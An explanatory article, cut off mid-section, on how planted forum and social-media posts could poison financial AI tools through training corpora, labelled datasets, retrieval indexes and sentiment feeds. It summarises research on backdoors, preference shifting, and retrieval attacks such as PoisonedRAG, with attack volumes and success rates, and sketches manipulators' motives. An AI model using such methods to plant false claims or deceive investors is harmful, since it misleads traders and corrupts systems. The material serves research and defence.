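# Poisoning of financial AI tools through forum and social media text

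## What are these tools, and where does forum text enter them?

Poisoning a financial AI tool through forum text means posting text online so that an AI system that helps people invest will read it and change its output. Investors use such systems to answer questions about companies, to score how favourably people talk about a stock, to forecast prices and, in 2026, to place orders from retail accounts. Many of these systems take in user-generated content (UGC), which is the posts, comments and edits that users add to platforms such as Reddit, Wikipedia or X. Anyone who can open an account on these platforms can therefore try to influence the systems' output. *Planted text* is text posted or published for that purpose.

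Most of these tools contain a language model, a program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. After "the company cut its dividend and its shares", a good model gives most of the probability to words like "fell". Developers build the model in stages. In pretraining, they run it over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, after each batch of predictions. This teaches it things like what a dividend is and which firms make chips. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller set of examples for one job. For a sentiment model, they might use several thousand sentences about companies, each labeled positive, negative or neutral.

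Other tools look up text before answering, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When an investor asks why a retailer's margins fell, a component called the retriever ranks stored passages by their relevance to the question and passes the top few (the top *k*) to the language model, which answers from them. RAG usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so "profit warning" is close to "lowers earnings guidance" even though the two phrases share no words. If the retriever selects a planted post, the post becomes part of the model's input but doesn't change the model itself, as training on it would.

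### One post, followed through four entry points

Larkmoor Instruments is an invented company that makes water meters. A stock forum user writes that a large utility has just signed a ten-year contract with Larkmoor, but no such contract exists.

A web crawler, a program that follows links and copies pages, may save the thread. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes such copies of the web, and developers filter them into training corpora such as C4, which Google researchers made. If the post gets past the filters, it becomes a few dozen words among many billions, and a model that trains on them may become very slightly more likely to connect Larkmoor with a utility contract. The post can't have this effect until a developer trains and releases a new model, which can take months. After that, nobody can delete the post from the model's weights the way a moderator can delete it from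 a forum. Getting planted text into training data is called *corpus poisoning*. The chance that a text on a web page ends up in a finished corpus, its *inclusion probability*, is well below one because crawlers miss pages and filters discard much of what the crawlers fetch.

How easily forum text enters this way depends on who picks the training text. In 2023 Shijie Wu and colleagues at Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model for financial work. A little over half of its training text, about 363 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), came from the company's own collection of news, filings, press releases and pages from financial websites, which was carefully curated by the standards of web-scale corpora. Another 345 billion tokens came from public collections, including C4, Wikipedia and The Pile, which contains comments from Hacker News, a technology forum. So even this model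 trained on some forum text, though little of it can have been about small stocks.

FinGPT, an open-source project that Hongyang Yang, Xiao-Yang Liu and Christina Dan Wang started the same year, has no archive like Bloomberg's, so its pipeline gathers publicly accessible text from the internet. Its sources include news sites, company filings and social platforms such as Twitter, Reddit and China's Weibo.

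FinGPT's developers also fine-tuned sentiment models on labelled news and tweets, and the Larkmoor post could enter training data through a labelled dataset too. On StockTwits, a social network for traders, users can tag their posts as bullish or bearish, and researchers have used these tags as training labels. Whoever wrote the Larkmoor post would then control both the example and its label. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, separates label-level poisoning (tampering with the labels) from instance-level poisoning (adding new examples). A post with a self-chosen tag does a bit of both. A sentiment model would learn a slightly stronger link between the post's wording and a positive score, but hardly anything about Larkmoor itself, so the effect would carry over to any company that people describe in the same words.

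A document index can take in the post much sooner. The operator of a RAG system copies forum threads into a store and computes an embedding for each passage. When an investor asks whether Larkmoor has won new business, the post matches the question closely, and for a small company it may be one of the few texts that match at all. If the retriever ranks the post in the top *k*, the model reads it with the other results. This is *exposure*, and getting planted text into the documents a system looks up is *retrieval poisoning*. Assistants that search the live web don't need their own store, because a search engine does the ranking. ChatGPT, Perplexity and Grok can all search the web before they answer, and Grok can also search posts on X. With retrieval, deleting the thread does help, because the post stops reaching the model once the index is updated.

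The last way forum text enters is through a *sentiment feed*, a data product that turns many posts into scores of how favourably people discuss a security. The most prominent new one comes from Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), the owner of the New York Stock Exchange. In February 2025 ICE agreed with Reddit to build products on Reddit's Data API, the interface through which programs fetch posts, and listed algorithmic trading among the possible uses (Intercontinental Exchange, 2025). ICE launched Reddit Signals and Sentiment on 28 January 2026. At launch, Intercontinental Exchange (2026) said the service offers real-time and historical sentiment scores and a daily graph of the companies, products and other entities that are trending or that people discuss together. According to ICE's product catalogue, the tool scans all subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), scores both posts and comments,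 and links each mention of a stock or fund to an identifier in ICE's securities database. Clients get a near real-time stream, an end-of-day report with upvote and downvote data, and a history back to 2020 for testing strategies.

In such a feed, the client would see Larkmoor's score rise slightly but would not see the post or its mention of the contract. If the score works anything like an average, one post might move it a good deal when there are only four, but hardly at all when there are thousands. ICE also anonymises the user data, which protects the people who post but means that a client who has only the scores cannot check whether ten favourable comments came from ten people. Neither the launch announcement nor the catalogue entry explains how ICE treats automated accounts or coordinated posting. The company may well screen for both, since the problem is obvious, but a buyer would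 have to ask.

### Agents that can place the order

For most retail investors, a person used to decide whether to trade on outputs like these. In 2026 several brokers began to change that by allowing *trading agents*, language-model systems that read market data and text and decide whether to buy, sell or hold.

Public, an American brokerage, began offering agents to selected members on 31 March (Public, 2026). A customer describes a strategy in plain English, answers follow-up questions, and activates the agent, which then watches the market and trades on those instructions. Robinhood opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May. These connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI systems to outside services, and trade from a separate account that at first could hold only shares (Robinhood, 2026).

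Four months later Robinhood added agents that need no technical skill to set up. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of its roughly 29 million customers would get access, with a choice of OpenAI and Anthropic models. More than 150,000 customers had already opened agent accounts under the earlier arrangement. Roberts also reported nearly 30 million agent transactions a day, or about 200 for each of those accounts, so the figure presumably counts more than completed trades.

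Interactive Brokers (2026) connected its accounts to Anthropic's Claude on 1 June. It added ChatGPT and Grok, along with options and futures, on 22 June, and opened the connection to a wider range of MCP tools, including Perplexity, on 28 July. The AI drafts an instruction, which goes to market only after the client reviews it and turns it into an order. Robinhood's safeguard is looser. According to *Put institutional power to work*, Robinhood's product page for its agents, approval of each trade is on by default, but a customer can tell an agent to act without asking.

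Whether any of these agents would read the Larkmoor post depends first on the instruction. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests telling an agent to buy $100 of a stock whenever its price drops 2% or more in a day. An agent that does only this doesn't need to read forums. Another suggested prompt is for a bull and a bear case based on news, "social sentiment" and recent quotes. An agent given that prompt might well search for what people have posted.

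It also depends on where the agent gets its text, which some vendors disclose more fully than others. ICE names Reddit, which is its selling point. FinGPT's code is public, so anyone can see which platforms it collects from. The brokers are much vaguer. Robinhood mentions social sentiment but names no forum. Roberts identifies two outside data providers that Robinhood's agents can use, Unusual Whales and the crypto-focused Token Terminal, but it is unclear whether posts feed into their data. The three Interactive Brokers announcements do not mention forum data. Public's *Agents*, a help article, refers to real-time and historical market data, and Public promises that its agents stay on its own infrastructure. That suggests the agents do not browse forums, though a data supplier might.

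This silence is partly because the broker does not choose what a customer's outside assistant searches. Robinhood states that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" third-party agents. Experiments therefore have to assume what the agents read. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) attacked simulated trading agents with fabricated news. They assumed an agent whose news pipeline takes in channels such as X, Reddit and investor forums without checking accuracy. That design is plausible, but none of the three brokers has confirmed that its customers' agents work that way.

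### Poisoning, prompt injection, error and hype

Prompt injection also uses text planted by an outsider, and people often confuse it with poisoning. A prompt injection hides an instruction in something the system will read, such as a line in a web page telling the assistant to disregard its user. The Larkmoor post instead puts a false claim where the system looks for information, and a tool that follows its owner's instructions exactly will use it. A defence that searches for hidden instructions will not find any in the post. Wang and Saxena describe prompt injection as an attack on the control plane (the system's instructions) and fabricated news as an attack on the data plane (the evidence those instructions direct the system to act on).

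Authors make the remaining distinctions differently. Zeng and colleagues place data poisoning at the stage when a model is trained or updated, and prompt injection in its day-to-day operation. Wang and Saxena add a class for false information that reaches an agent through an open feed. They separate it from retrieval poisoning because retrieval poisoning requires write access to a curated store of documents. That distinction weakens when the store consists of forum threads, since anyone with a forum account can write to it.

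Planted text differs from an honest mistake only in the author's purpose. If the user had misread a press release about another meter company, the post would contain the same words and have the same effect on a RAG system. Ordinary hype is even harder to classify. A shareholder who is convinced that a contract is coming and says so every day wants other people to buy the stock, but has probably never thought about AI readers. Forums are full of such posts, and a sentiment feed that picks them up is working as designed, because hype is a form of sentiment. No tool can determine an author's purpose from the words alone. For the same reason, an experiment that inserts a false post measures the effect of false posts regardless of who writes them or why.

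### Who would plant text, and for what

A promoter of a stock or crypto token has the most familiar motive. In a pump-and-dump scheme, the promoter buys first, talks the price up, and then sells to the people who believed the claims. Trading agents could make it easier to raise the price because, as Wang and Saxena point out, the agents would supply the trading volume that a manipulator otherwise has to generate. The promoter needs the price to move soon, so live search and sentiment feeds are far more useful than a training corpus that might go into a new model next year.

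A dishonest short seller wants the price to fall instead. Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, and Wang and Saxena describe a seller who takes the position, posts fake bad news, waits for agents to sell and then buys back. Short sellers who publish true research under their own names are not doing this. Profiting from fake posts is harder than writing them, since it leaves a trading record and requires capital, a broker and quick execution. The attacker in Wang and Saxena's experiments has none of those three and can only push other people's trades in a chosen direction.

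Marketers can benefit without holding a market position if an assistant names their fund, broker or credit card when someone asks for a recommendation. The planted text can be true, as long as it is flattering and looks as if a customer wrote it. It causes no jump in price, so there is little for anyone to notice. Pretraining is a slow route, but it can suit marketers because a favourable association in the weights lasts for as long as people use the model.

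A vandal gains only the satisfaction of seeing the tool repeat nonsense. The damage to an investor who acts on it is the same as in an attack made for profit, but investigators will not find an account that profited.

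## Can a forum comment enter a training corpus and change the model?

Most early research on poisoned training data assumed the attacker had access to the data. A typical experiment altered a small share of it and measured the effect on the model. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined how an outsider would get altered data into a large collection, and found two ways that need no special access.

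One way to poison a training corpus is to buy expired web addresses. Image collections such as LAION-400M are too large and too legally awkward to distribute as files, so the maintainers publish a list of addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images. When the owner of an address stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put up different images, which later users will download under the old captions. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or in COYO-700M, a similar collection. To find out whether people still used the lists, they bought some expired addresses, served no images, and counted the requests. They saw more than 800 downloads that a real attacker could have poisoned.

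An attacker can also time a false edit to Wikipedia so that it enters the training data. Editors usually revert vandalism within minutes, but developers train on snapshots of the encyclopedia, and the snapshot software copies articles in a predictable order. An edit made shortly before an article is copied stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon removes it from the live page. Using 18 months of edit records, Carlini and colleagues estimated that such edits could reach 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They made no edits themselves, and their estimate does not account for the bans and rate limits a real attacker would face.

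The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already used the expired-address method, and found only a squatter showing adverts. After they reported the weakness, the maintainers of six datasets published digital fingerprints of their images, so that anyone downloading the images could detect if one had been swapped.

Neither method is much use to someone posting on a stock forum. The address lists are mostly for images, and Wikipedia is a tiny part of a modern text corpus, most of which comes from Common Crawl. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted earlier copy to compare a page with and no editor who reviews changes.

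### From comment box to corpus

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment on an ordinary web page would reach a finished corpus. Their method, HALFLIFE, splits the inclusion probability into three factors:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured) × P(not filtered) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

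P(injectable) is the chance that a crawled page has a place for outsiders to write. Graf and colleagues searched 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release for code that comment systems add, and found it on 3.4% of the pages.

P(captured) is the chance that the comment remains after software removes the page's menus and layout and extracts its plain text. To measure it, the researchers replaced the real comments in saved copies of pages with their own short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words. The extraction tool kept 71.9% of them.

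P(not filtered) is the probability that a page survives the cleaning that follows. Graf and colleagues used the filters from Dolma 3, an open corpus built for the OLMo family of models. Rules first remove pages that come from blocklisted addresses, have an unsuitable length, repeat themselves or contain too many symbols, and 28.8% of pages pass. A language filter then keeps the 40.4% of those pages that are probably in English. Finally, a classifier scores the quality of the writing, and 47.1% of the remaining pages score high enough. Multiplying the three rates gives a P(not filtered) of 5.5%.

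Here is what happens to a million crawled pages at these rates, if an attacker comments wherever a page allows it:

| Stage | Share that passes | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| Page has a comment system | 3.4% | 34,000 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 24,400 |
| Page passes the rules | 28.8% | 7,000 |
| Page passes the language filter | 40.4% | 2,800 |
| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 1,300 |

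The paper reports the result as 0.15% in its introduction and 0.13% in its analysis. Multiplying the factors gives 0.134%, and the difference does not affect anything below.

Most of the loss comes from pages that have no comment box, which an attacker can easily skip. The user who invented the Larkmoor contract has already found a page that takes posts, so the relevant figure for that post is the product of the last two factors, about 4%. This assumes that stock forum threads match the average page with comments on both factors. Graf and colleagues did not measure stock forums separately.

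The filters keep or drop whole pages, so whether a comment gets through depends mainly on the page around it. On a well-written page, a planted comment apparently gets through about as easily as a natural one. Pages with their natural comments passed at a rate of 7.2%, compared with 5.5% for pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

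Graf and colleagues compare their 0.13% with Wikipedia, which supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, and conclude that comments could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes. The 0.13% is an upper limit, because an attacker would have to comment on every page in Common Crawl that has a comment system to reach it. Many of those pages also require an account. In a separate, larger count of 372,883 pages with comment systems, only 84,429 accepted comments without an account. An attacker who used only these would have an inclusion probability of about 0.03%. Creating an account on one forum is easy, but creating accounts on thousands of unrelated websites is a lot of work.

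The estimate also rests on simulation. Graf and colleagues posted comments only to their own installations of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments. Live sites have spam filters, moderators and bot defences that are not visible in a page's code, so the true rate is probably lower. Commercial developers may also crawl and filter differently, which could raise or lower the rate.

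### Adverts fail, and plain claims survive rewriting

Outsiders can also put text on other people's websites through automated advertising exchanges, and no moderator deletes it. Graf and colleagues found that this route fails because the crawler never saves the advert's text. Common Crawl stores a page without running its scripts, and an advert appears only when a script requests it. Of more than a million advertising slots they examined in the crawl data, 92.9% were empty placeholders, and none held a text advert.

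They then loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser, as some crawlers do. Most slots now filled, but 75.9% of them held a separate document inside a frame, which the browser isolates from the surrounding page. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but it was Google's own topic suggestions and stray bits of code.

Comments that get past the filters may still be reworded, because some developers have a language model rewrite crawled pages in cleaner prose before training. Graf and colleagues simulated this step by planting four kinds of text in pages that had passed every filter, then asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase the pages paragraph by paragraph. Strings of random characters survived in 1.2% of the documents, and word-for-word repetitions of an instruction survived in 1.0%. Harmful answers often survived, but the unusual code word attached to them survived in only 6.7%. Claims that one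 company is better than another survived in 65.3%.

This is expected, because a good paraphrase keeps the claim and drops the noise. Rewriting therefore protects best against text that looks strange, and less well against an ordinary-looking false statement, such as one that a utility has signed a ten-year contract.

### How 250 documents can plant a backdoor

Even if an attacker's texts enter the training corpus, a few among billions of genuine texts might have no effect on the model. The number needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

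The best-studied case is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular string, called the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training text, each containing ordinary prose followed by a trigger and then gibberish. If the backdoor worked, the model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish.

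The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Researchers had usually described poisoning as a percentage of the data, which makes large models look safer because their corpora are much bigger. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that, for a backdoor of this kind, the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the data.

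Graf and colleagues combine this threshold with their own estimate that each attempted page has a 0.13% chance of inclusion. To get 250 successes, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (250 ÷ 0.0013). Only 3.4% of those pages have comment systems, so the attacker would post about 6,400 comments. A program could do that quickly if nobody stopped it.

The two findings fit together less closely than they appear to. The documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, while a comment of 37.5 words is about 50. Neither group tested whether 250 texts of that length would be enough. Rewriting also removes gibberish almost completely. In a related experiment with a trigger that made the model switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive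 the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested a similar attack on models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into chat assistants. A backdoor that made the models output gibberish survived the chat training when planted text made up 0.001% of the 100 billion tokens, or one million tokens.

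A backdoor of this kind would suit the vandal better than the promoter. If the trigger were a company's name, an assistant might produce nonsense whenever someone asked about the company. A promoter needs the assistant to give a sensible answer that favours one stock, and to give it to people who have never seen any trigger.

### Shifting a preference

Zhang and colleagues also tried to make a model prefer one rival over another without a trigger. They wrote simulated conversations in which the assistant always recommended the same side, using 50 pairs of competing products or companies, such as Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna. They used another 50 pairs to teach false facts, such as that Mont Blanc is taller than Everest. The planted text made up 100 million, or 0.1%, of the training tokens.

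Zhang and colleagues then trained the models on examples of good answers, and then on pairs of better and worse answers, which are common steps in making an assistant. The models still gave answers favouring the planted side more often than clean models did on questions that had not appeared in the planted text. The researchers tested this attack only at 0.1%, so they did not establish the smallest amount of planted text that would work.

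They considered 0.1% a realistic amount because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the corpus they sampled from, so an attacker who could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia would control about 0.27% of that corpus. This looks doubtful for newer corpora. If Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, even altering all of Wikipedia would not reach 0.1%, though a count of documents is not quite comparable with a count of tokens.

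Graf and colleagues repeated the preference test with less planted text and in more natural formats. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, to favour Boeing over Airbus, Pfizer over Moderna, or the carmaker Citroen over Renault. For each pair they wrote 60 short questions with answers that praised the chosen company for qualities such as safety, cost and comfort. They put 40 into the training data and kept 20 for testing. In the test they swapped the company names in each answer and checked which version the model assigned a higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference, and the clean models scored between 51% and 57%.

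The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added to the score, averaged over the three pairs. The rates are shares of all training tokens. "Tuned" refers to the same models after instruction tuning, which trains a model on example questions and good answers so that it behaves like an assistant.

| Parameters | Raw, 0.001% | Raw, 0.01% | Raw, 0.1% | Tuned, 0.001% | Tuned, 0.01% | Tuned, 0.1% |
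|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +3.0 | +9.5 | +18.6 | +1.8 | +5.5 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +4.7 | +16.0 | +20.1 | +3.1 | +5.3 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +6.5 | +15.1 | +19.6 | +4.2 | +2.9 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +11.1 | +17.6 | +20.7 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +11.2 | +18.7 | +19.0 | +2.3 | +3.3 | +2.6 |

Before instruction tuning, the planted text had a clear effect. At the lowest rate, the largest model went from 52.5% to 63.7%. Instruction tuning removed most of the shift, especially in the larger models. At the 0.1% rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift and the largest about 14%. The largest model's remaining shift was two or three points, and it barely changed with a hundred times as much planted text. With only 20 test questions for each pair of companies, a shift that small could easily be noise.

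These results came from planted text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, a format that a filter could spot. At the 0.1% rate, Graf and colleagues also tried simple question-and-answer markers and plain text with no markers. In the raw models, all three formats worked about equally well. After tuning, the plain text, which looks most like a real forum comment, had no measurable effect on the largest model.

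The planted preferences outlasted tuning in one study and mostly faded in the other. Zhang and colleagues trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, planted far more text and used different tuning data, and any of these could explain the different results. The commercial models behind most assistants are much larger than those in either study and are tuned for much longer. The trend in the table suggests that this would weaken a planted preference further, but five small models are weak evidence.

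### Counting the comments

The largest model in the preference experiment trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a rate of 0.001% comes to 520,000 tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per comment, the attacker would need just over 10,000 comments in the finished corpus. With an inclusion probability of 0.13%, the attacker would have to try nearly 8 million pages and post about 260,000 comments.

The two attacks need a similar volume of text: 420,000 tokens for the 250 backdoor documents and 520,000 for the comments. But because comments are shorter, the attacker needs about 40 times as many separate texts, and each one has to get past the filters. The comments also have a much weaker effect. The backdoor reliably produced gibberish, while the preference moved by 11 points before tuning and by about two afterwards.

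The likely reason for the difference is competition from other text. A made-up trigger appears nowhere else in the corpus, so the planted documents are the only evidence about what follows it. Instruction tuning doesn't correct the association either, because the trigger never comes up. A planted comparison of Boeing and Airbus has to compete with everything else written about the two companies. Its effect also has to carry over to differently worded questions, which are close to the ordinary questions that tuning covers. This explanation fits the results, but no one ran an experiment to isolate it. Souly and colleagues list the data needs of different behaviours as a subject for future work.

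If the explanation is right, Larkmoor, a small maker of water meters, is more exposed than Boeing. Few people write about Larkmoor, so little other text would contradict a planted claim, and the company's name would work a little like a trigger. The preference experiments used only well-known companies and products, so they can't confirm this.

They also don't show whether a preference depends on the share of planted text or on its amount, which matters a great deal for commercial models. For a model trained on ten trillion tokens, a share of 0.001% is 100 million tokens, or 2 million comments. If the preference depends on the amount instead, about 10,000 comments might be enough, however large the training set.

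Graf and colleagues' results tentatively suggest that the shift depends more on the amount of planted text than on its proportion of the training data, though they did not design the experiment to test this. Their 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points after training on about 260,000 planted tokens at the 0.01% rate. The 709-million model shifted by 11.1 points after about 284,000 at a tenth of that rate. Other pairs match less well. The 150-million model shifted by 16.0 points after 600,000 planted tokens, while the largest model shifted by only 11.2 after 520,000.

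Forty short texts contain only about 2,000 tokens, so an attacker would also have to post each one about 260 times to reach 520,000 tokens. A forum would probably delete a comment repeated that often. The attacker could use a language model to vary the wording, but the experiment did not test 10,000 different comments making the same point.

### Flipped labels and fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining corpora, and people often choose or check the examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. As in pretraining, the attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples.

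They also cite a 2023 experiment that is closer to finance. Wan and colleagues used as few as 100 poisoned examples to make T5, an older Google language model, treat arbitrary words and phrases as negative. If the phrase were a company's name, a sentiment tool trained this way might give a lower score to every article about the company.

*A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) tested attacks on sentiment models, using reviews of films, products and services. In one version, the researchers added a trigger phrase to a small share of the positive reviews, usually 5%, and left the labels unchanged. In another, they added it to between 0.2% and 0.5% of the negative reviews and changed those labels to positive. The first version needs more examples but is harder to catch because every label is correct. On StockTwits, where users label their own posts, anyone with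 an account can try either version.

A training set can also bias a model without containing false statements. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) counts a collection of news articles as poisoned if it over-represents one political side on some issues, even if the developer didn't intend the imbalance. A forum where most members own the stock under discussion has the same problem without any attacker.

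The best-known numbers on financial data come from attacks that change the labels and leave the inputs alone. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2022 attack by Gallagher and colleagues on a neural network that learns buy and sell signals from past prices. Gallagher's team ranked the training examples by how much profit each would have produced, and used the ranking to choose which labels to swap. According to Zeng and colleagues, swapping 10% of the labels increased losses by more than 130%.

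In the other experiment, Kure and colleagues (2025) flipped labels at random in a set of insurance claims, without any such ranking. With 5% of the labels flipped, the share of fraudulent claims that the model caught fell from 88% to 47%, again according to Zeng and colleagues.

Both results show that a modest number of wrong labels can seriously damage a financial model, but neither involves forum text. The attacker would need write access to a firm's own price or claims data, which a Reddit account does not provide. The same is true of *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which planted backdoors in models of financial transactions. In most cases, one to three particular transaction codes were enough to trigger the backdoor.

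The same survey, by Zeng and colleagues, also lists a 2016 forecasting study as poisoning, but that study is even further from training on planted text. Alfeld and colleagues altered the recent values that a price model uses to predict the next ones, and small changes produced large false spikes in forecasts of natural gas prices. The model was fixed and was not trained on the altered values.

Financial models also need frequent updates, which gives an attacker repeated chances to poison them. Zeng and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Zhan and colleagues added a few bad examples each time they retrained a classifier. The error rate was 0.21% after five rounds, 0.73% after ten, and 30% after fifteen. Someone watching overall accuracy would have noticed little in the first ten rounds. However, the data were artificial points on a plane, so the results don't show how fast a real sentiment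 model would drift.

For language models, the matching concern is continual pretraining, in which a developer updates an existing model by training it on new text. *Layer of Truth* (2025) investigates whether repeated misinformation in these updates can overwrite facts the model has already learned. A rumour that forum users repeat for weeks would enter an update in much the same way.

### Licensed posts, small corpora and models in use

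HALFLIFE describes comments that a crawler picks up from the open web. A developer who licenses Reddit's data gets the posts directly from the platform, so the 0.13% figure doesn't apply. Every open thread accepts comments by design, and there is no page layout for an extraction tool to strip away, so the first two factors would be close to one, apart from posts that moderators remove. The third factor is unknown. If the Dolma 3 filters applied unchanged, about one comment in 18 would get in, but those filters were designed for whole web pages. A licensee could also screen posts by votes or account age, which a web crawl seldom makes possible.

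A small financial corpus helps both the attacker and the developer. It draws on fewer sources, so an attacker has a better idea of where a post might count, and a planted claim competes with less text. But the developer can inspect a larger share of it. In a set of 5,000 labelled sentences, 100 planted ones make up 2%, and a careful team can read the whole set, which nobody can do with 52 billion tokens. BloombergGPT's half-curated corpus falls between the two.

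None of these studies attacked a financial model that customers were using. Graf and colleagues did not post to a live site, and Souly and colleagues state that they did not demonstrate a complete attack from planted document to finished assistant. Zeng and colleagues write that financial firms keep their data and systems private, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce results under real conditions.

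A successful attack would be difficult to recognise. If a customer noticed that an assistant kept recommending one broker, the cause could be planted comments, honest reviews or the broker's own marketing. Only someone who can search the training text could begin to tell which.

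## How does planted text win a place in a retrieval system's answer?

In a retrieval system, a planted comment competes only with the passages that match the investor's question, not with the billions of other words in a training corpus. Most of the research is on systems that search a stored collection of documents rather than the live web.

### From stored passages to an answer

The operator first cuts each document into chunks, because a whole annual report is too long to compare usefully with one question. *FinSage* (2025) describes a question-answering system for company filings and compares it with systems that use chunks of 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words. The retrieval system stores an embedding of each chunk in an index. When a question arrives, the system embeds it too and measures its similarity to each chunk.

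A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question *q* and a passage *p* whose embeddings each hold *n* numbers:

cos(q, p) = (q₁p₁ + … + qₙpₙ) / (√(q₁² + … + qₙ²) × √(p₁² + … + pₙ²))

If each embedding is an arrow, this formula compares the arrows' directions and ignores their lengths. A score of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.

Suppose an investor asks whether Larkmoor has won any new contracts. In this invented example, each embedding has two numbers. The first is high for texts about Larkmoor, and the second is high for texts about contracts. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, and no single number has a clear meaning. The question's embedding is (4, 3) and the planted post's is (15, 8), so the post scores (4×15 + 3×8) / (5×17) = 84/85, or about 0.99.

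| Passage | Embedding | Similarity | Rank without the post | Rank with the post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted post: utility signs ten-year contract | (15, 8) | 0.99 | – | 1 |
| Annual report: existing orders | (3, 4) | 0.96 | 1 | 2 |
| Quarterly update: sales are flat | (24, 7) | 0.94 | 2 | 3 |
| Trade article: Larkmoor loses a tender | (8, 15) | 0.91 | 3 | 4 |
| News item: new finance director | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 4 | 5 |

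With *k* = 3, the planted post ranks first and the article about the lost tender drops out. The formula does not account for who wrote a passage or whether it is true.

Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each shortlisted passage and reorders the list. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026), a study of questions about banks' financial statements, includes this step. A reranker also scores relevance, so a false post that answers the question directly should still rank high. The top *k* passages and the question then form the language model's prompt.

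### Retrieval and adoption

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted text must meet. The retriever must place it in the top *k*, and the model must adopt its claim after reading it. The chance of success is therefore:

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(adopted | retrieved)

The bar means "given that". If the retriever selects the Larkmoor post 80% of the time and the model repeats its claim in half of those cases, the attack succeeds 40% of the time. The equation assumes that the model never gives the planted answer without reading the planted text. To stay close to that assumption, some later studies use only questions the system answered correctly before the attack.

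Zou and colleagues showed that both conditions matter by testing texts that met only one. On Natural Questions, a set of questions answered from Wikipedia, a planted text that just repeated the question was always retrieved, but the system gave the wrong answer only 3% of the time. A text optimised only to force the wrong answer was never retrieved, and the system gave that answer 2% of the time.

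The researchers also tested plain false statements, which GPT-4 wrote to support the wrong answer, with nothing added to improve their ranking. These took about half of the retrieved places on Natural Questions and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, they succeeded every time. This test most closely resembles a forum user posting something untrue, although the researchers planted five statements for each question.

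The full attack also used five texts, each combining a false statement with wording that resembled the question. The attacker couldn't see the collection or query the system. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the attack succeeded on 97% of 100 questions from Natural Questions, whose collection holds 2.7 million texts. The rate was 99% on HotpotQA (5.2 million texts) and 91% on MS-MARCO (8.8 million), which is built from web pages. Zou and colleagues presented the work at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025.

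Giving the attacker the retriever's internal parameters made little difference with PaLM 2, and the rates were 97%, 94% and 90%. Keeping the choice of retriever secret therefore seems to offer little protection.

These results are less surprising than the size of the collections suggests. The model in these tests read only five texts from an index of millions, and the researchers had planted five. On Natural Questions, planted texts filled 96% of the retrieved places, so the model saw almost no genuine evidence. When the researchers retrieved more than five texts, genuine ones entered the prompt and the success rate fell.

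### Competition from correct passages

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences on five general question sets. They then measured the effect of genuine evidence directly by expanding each collection with passages that gave the correct answers. None of the attackers had access to the language model's parameters, though some had access to the retriever's.

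The table shows the results on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. A retrieval score of 1 would mean the system retrieved all the planted texts and nothing else. The CorruptRAG attack presents the correct answer as out of date.

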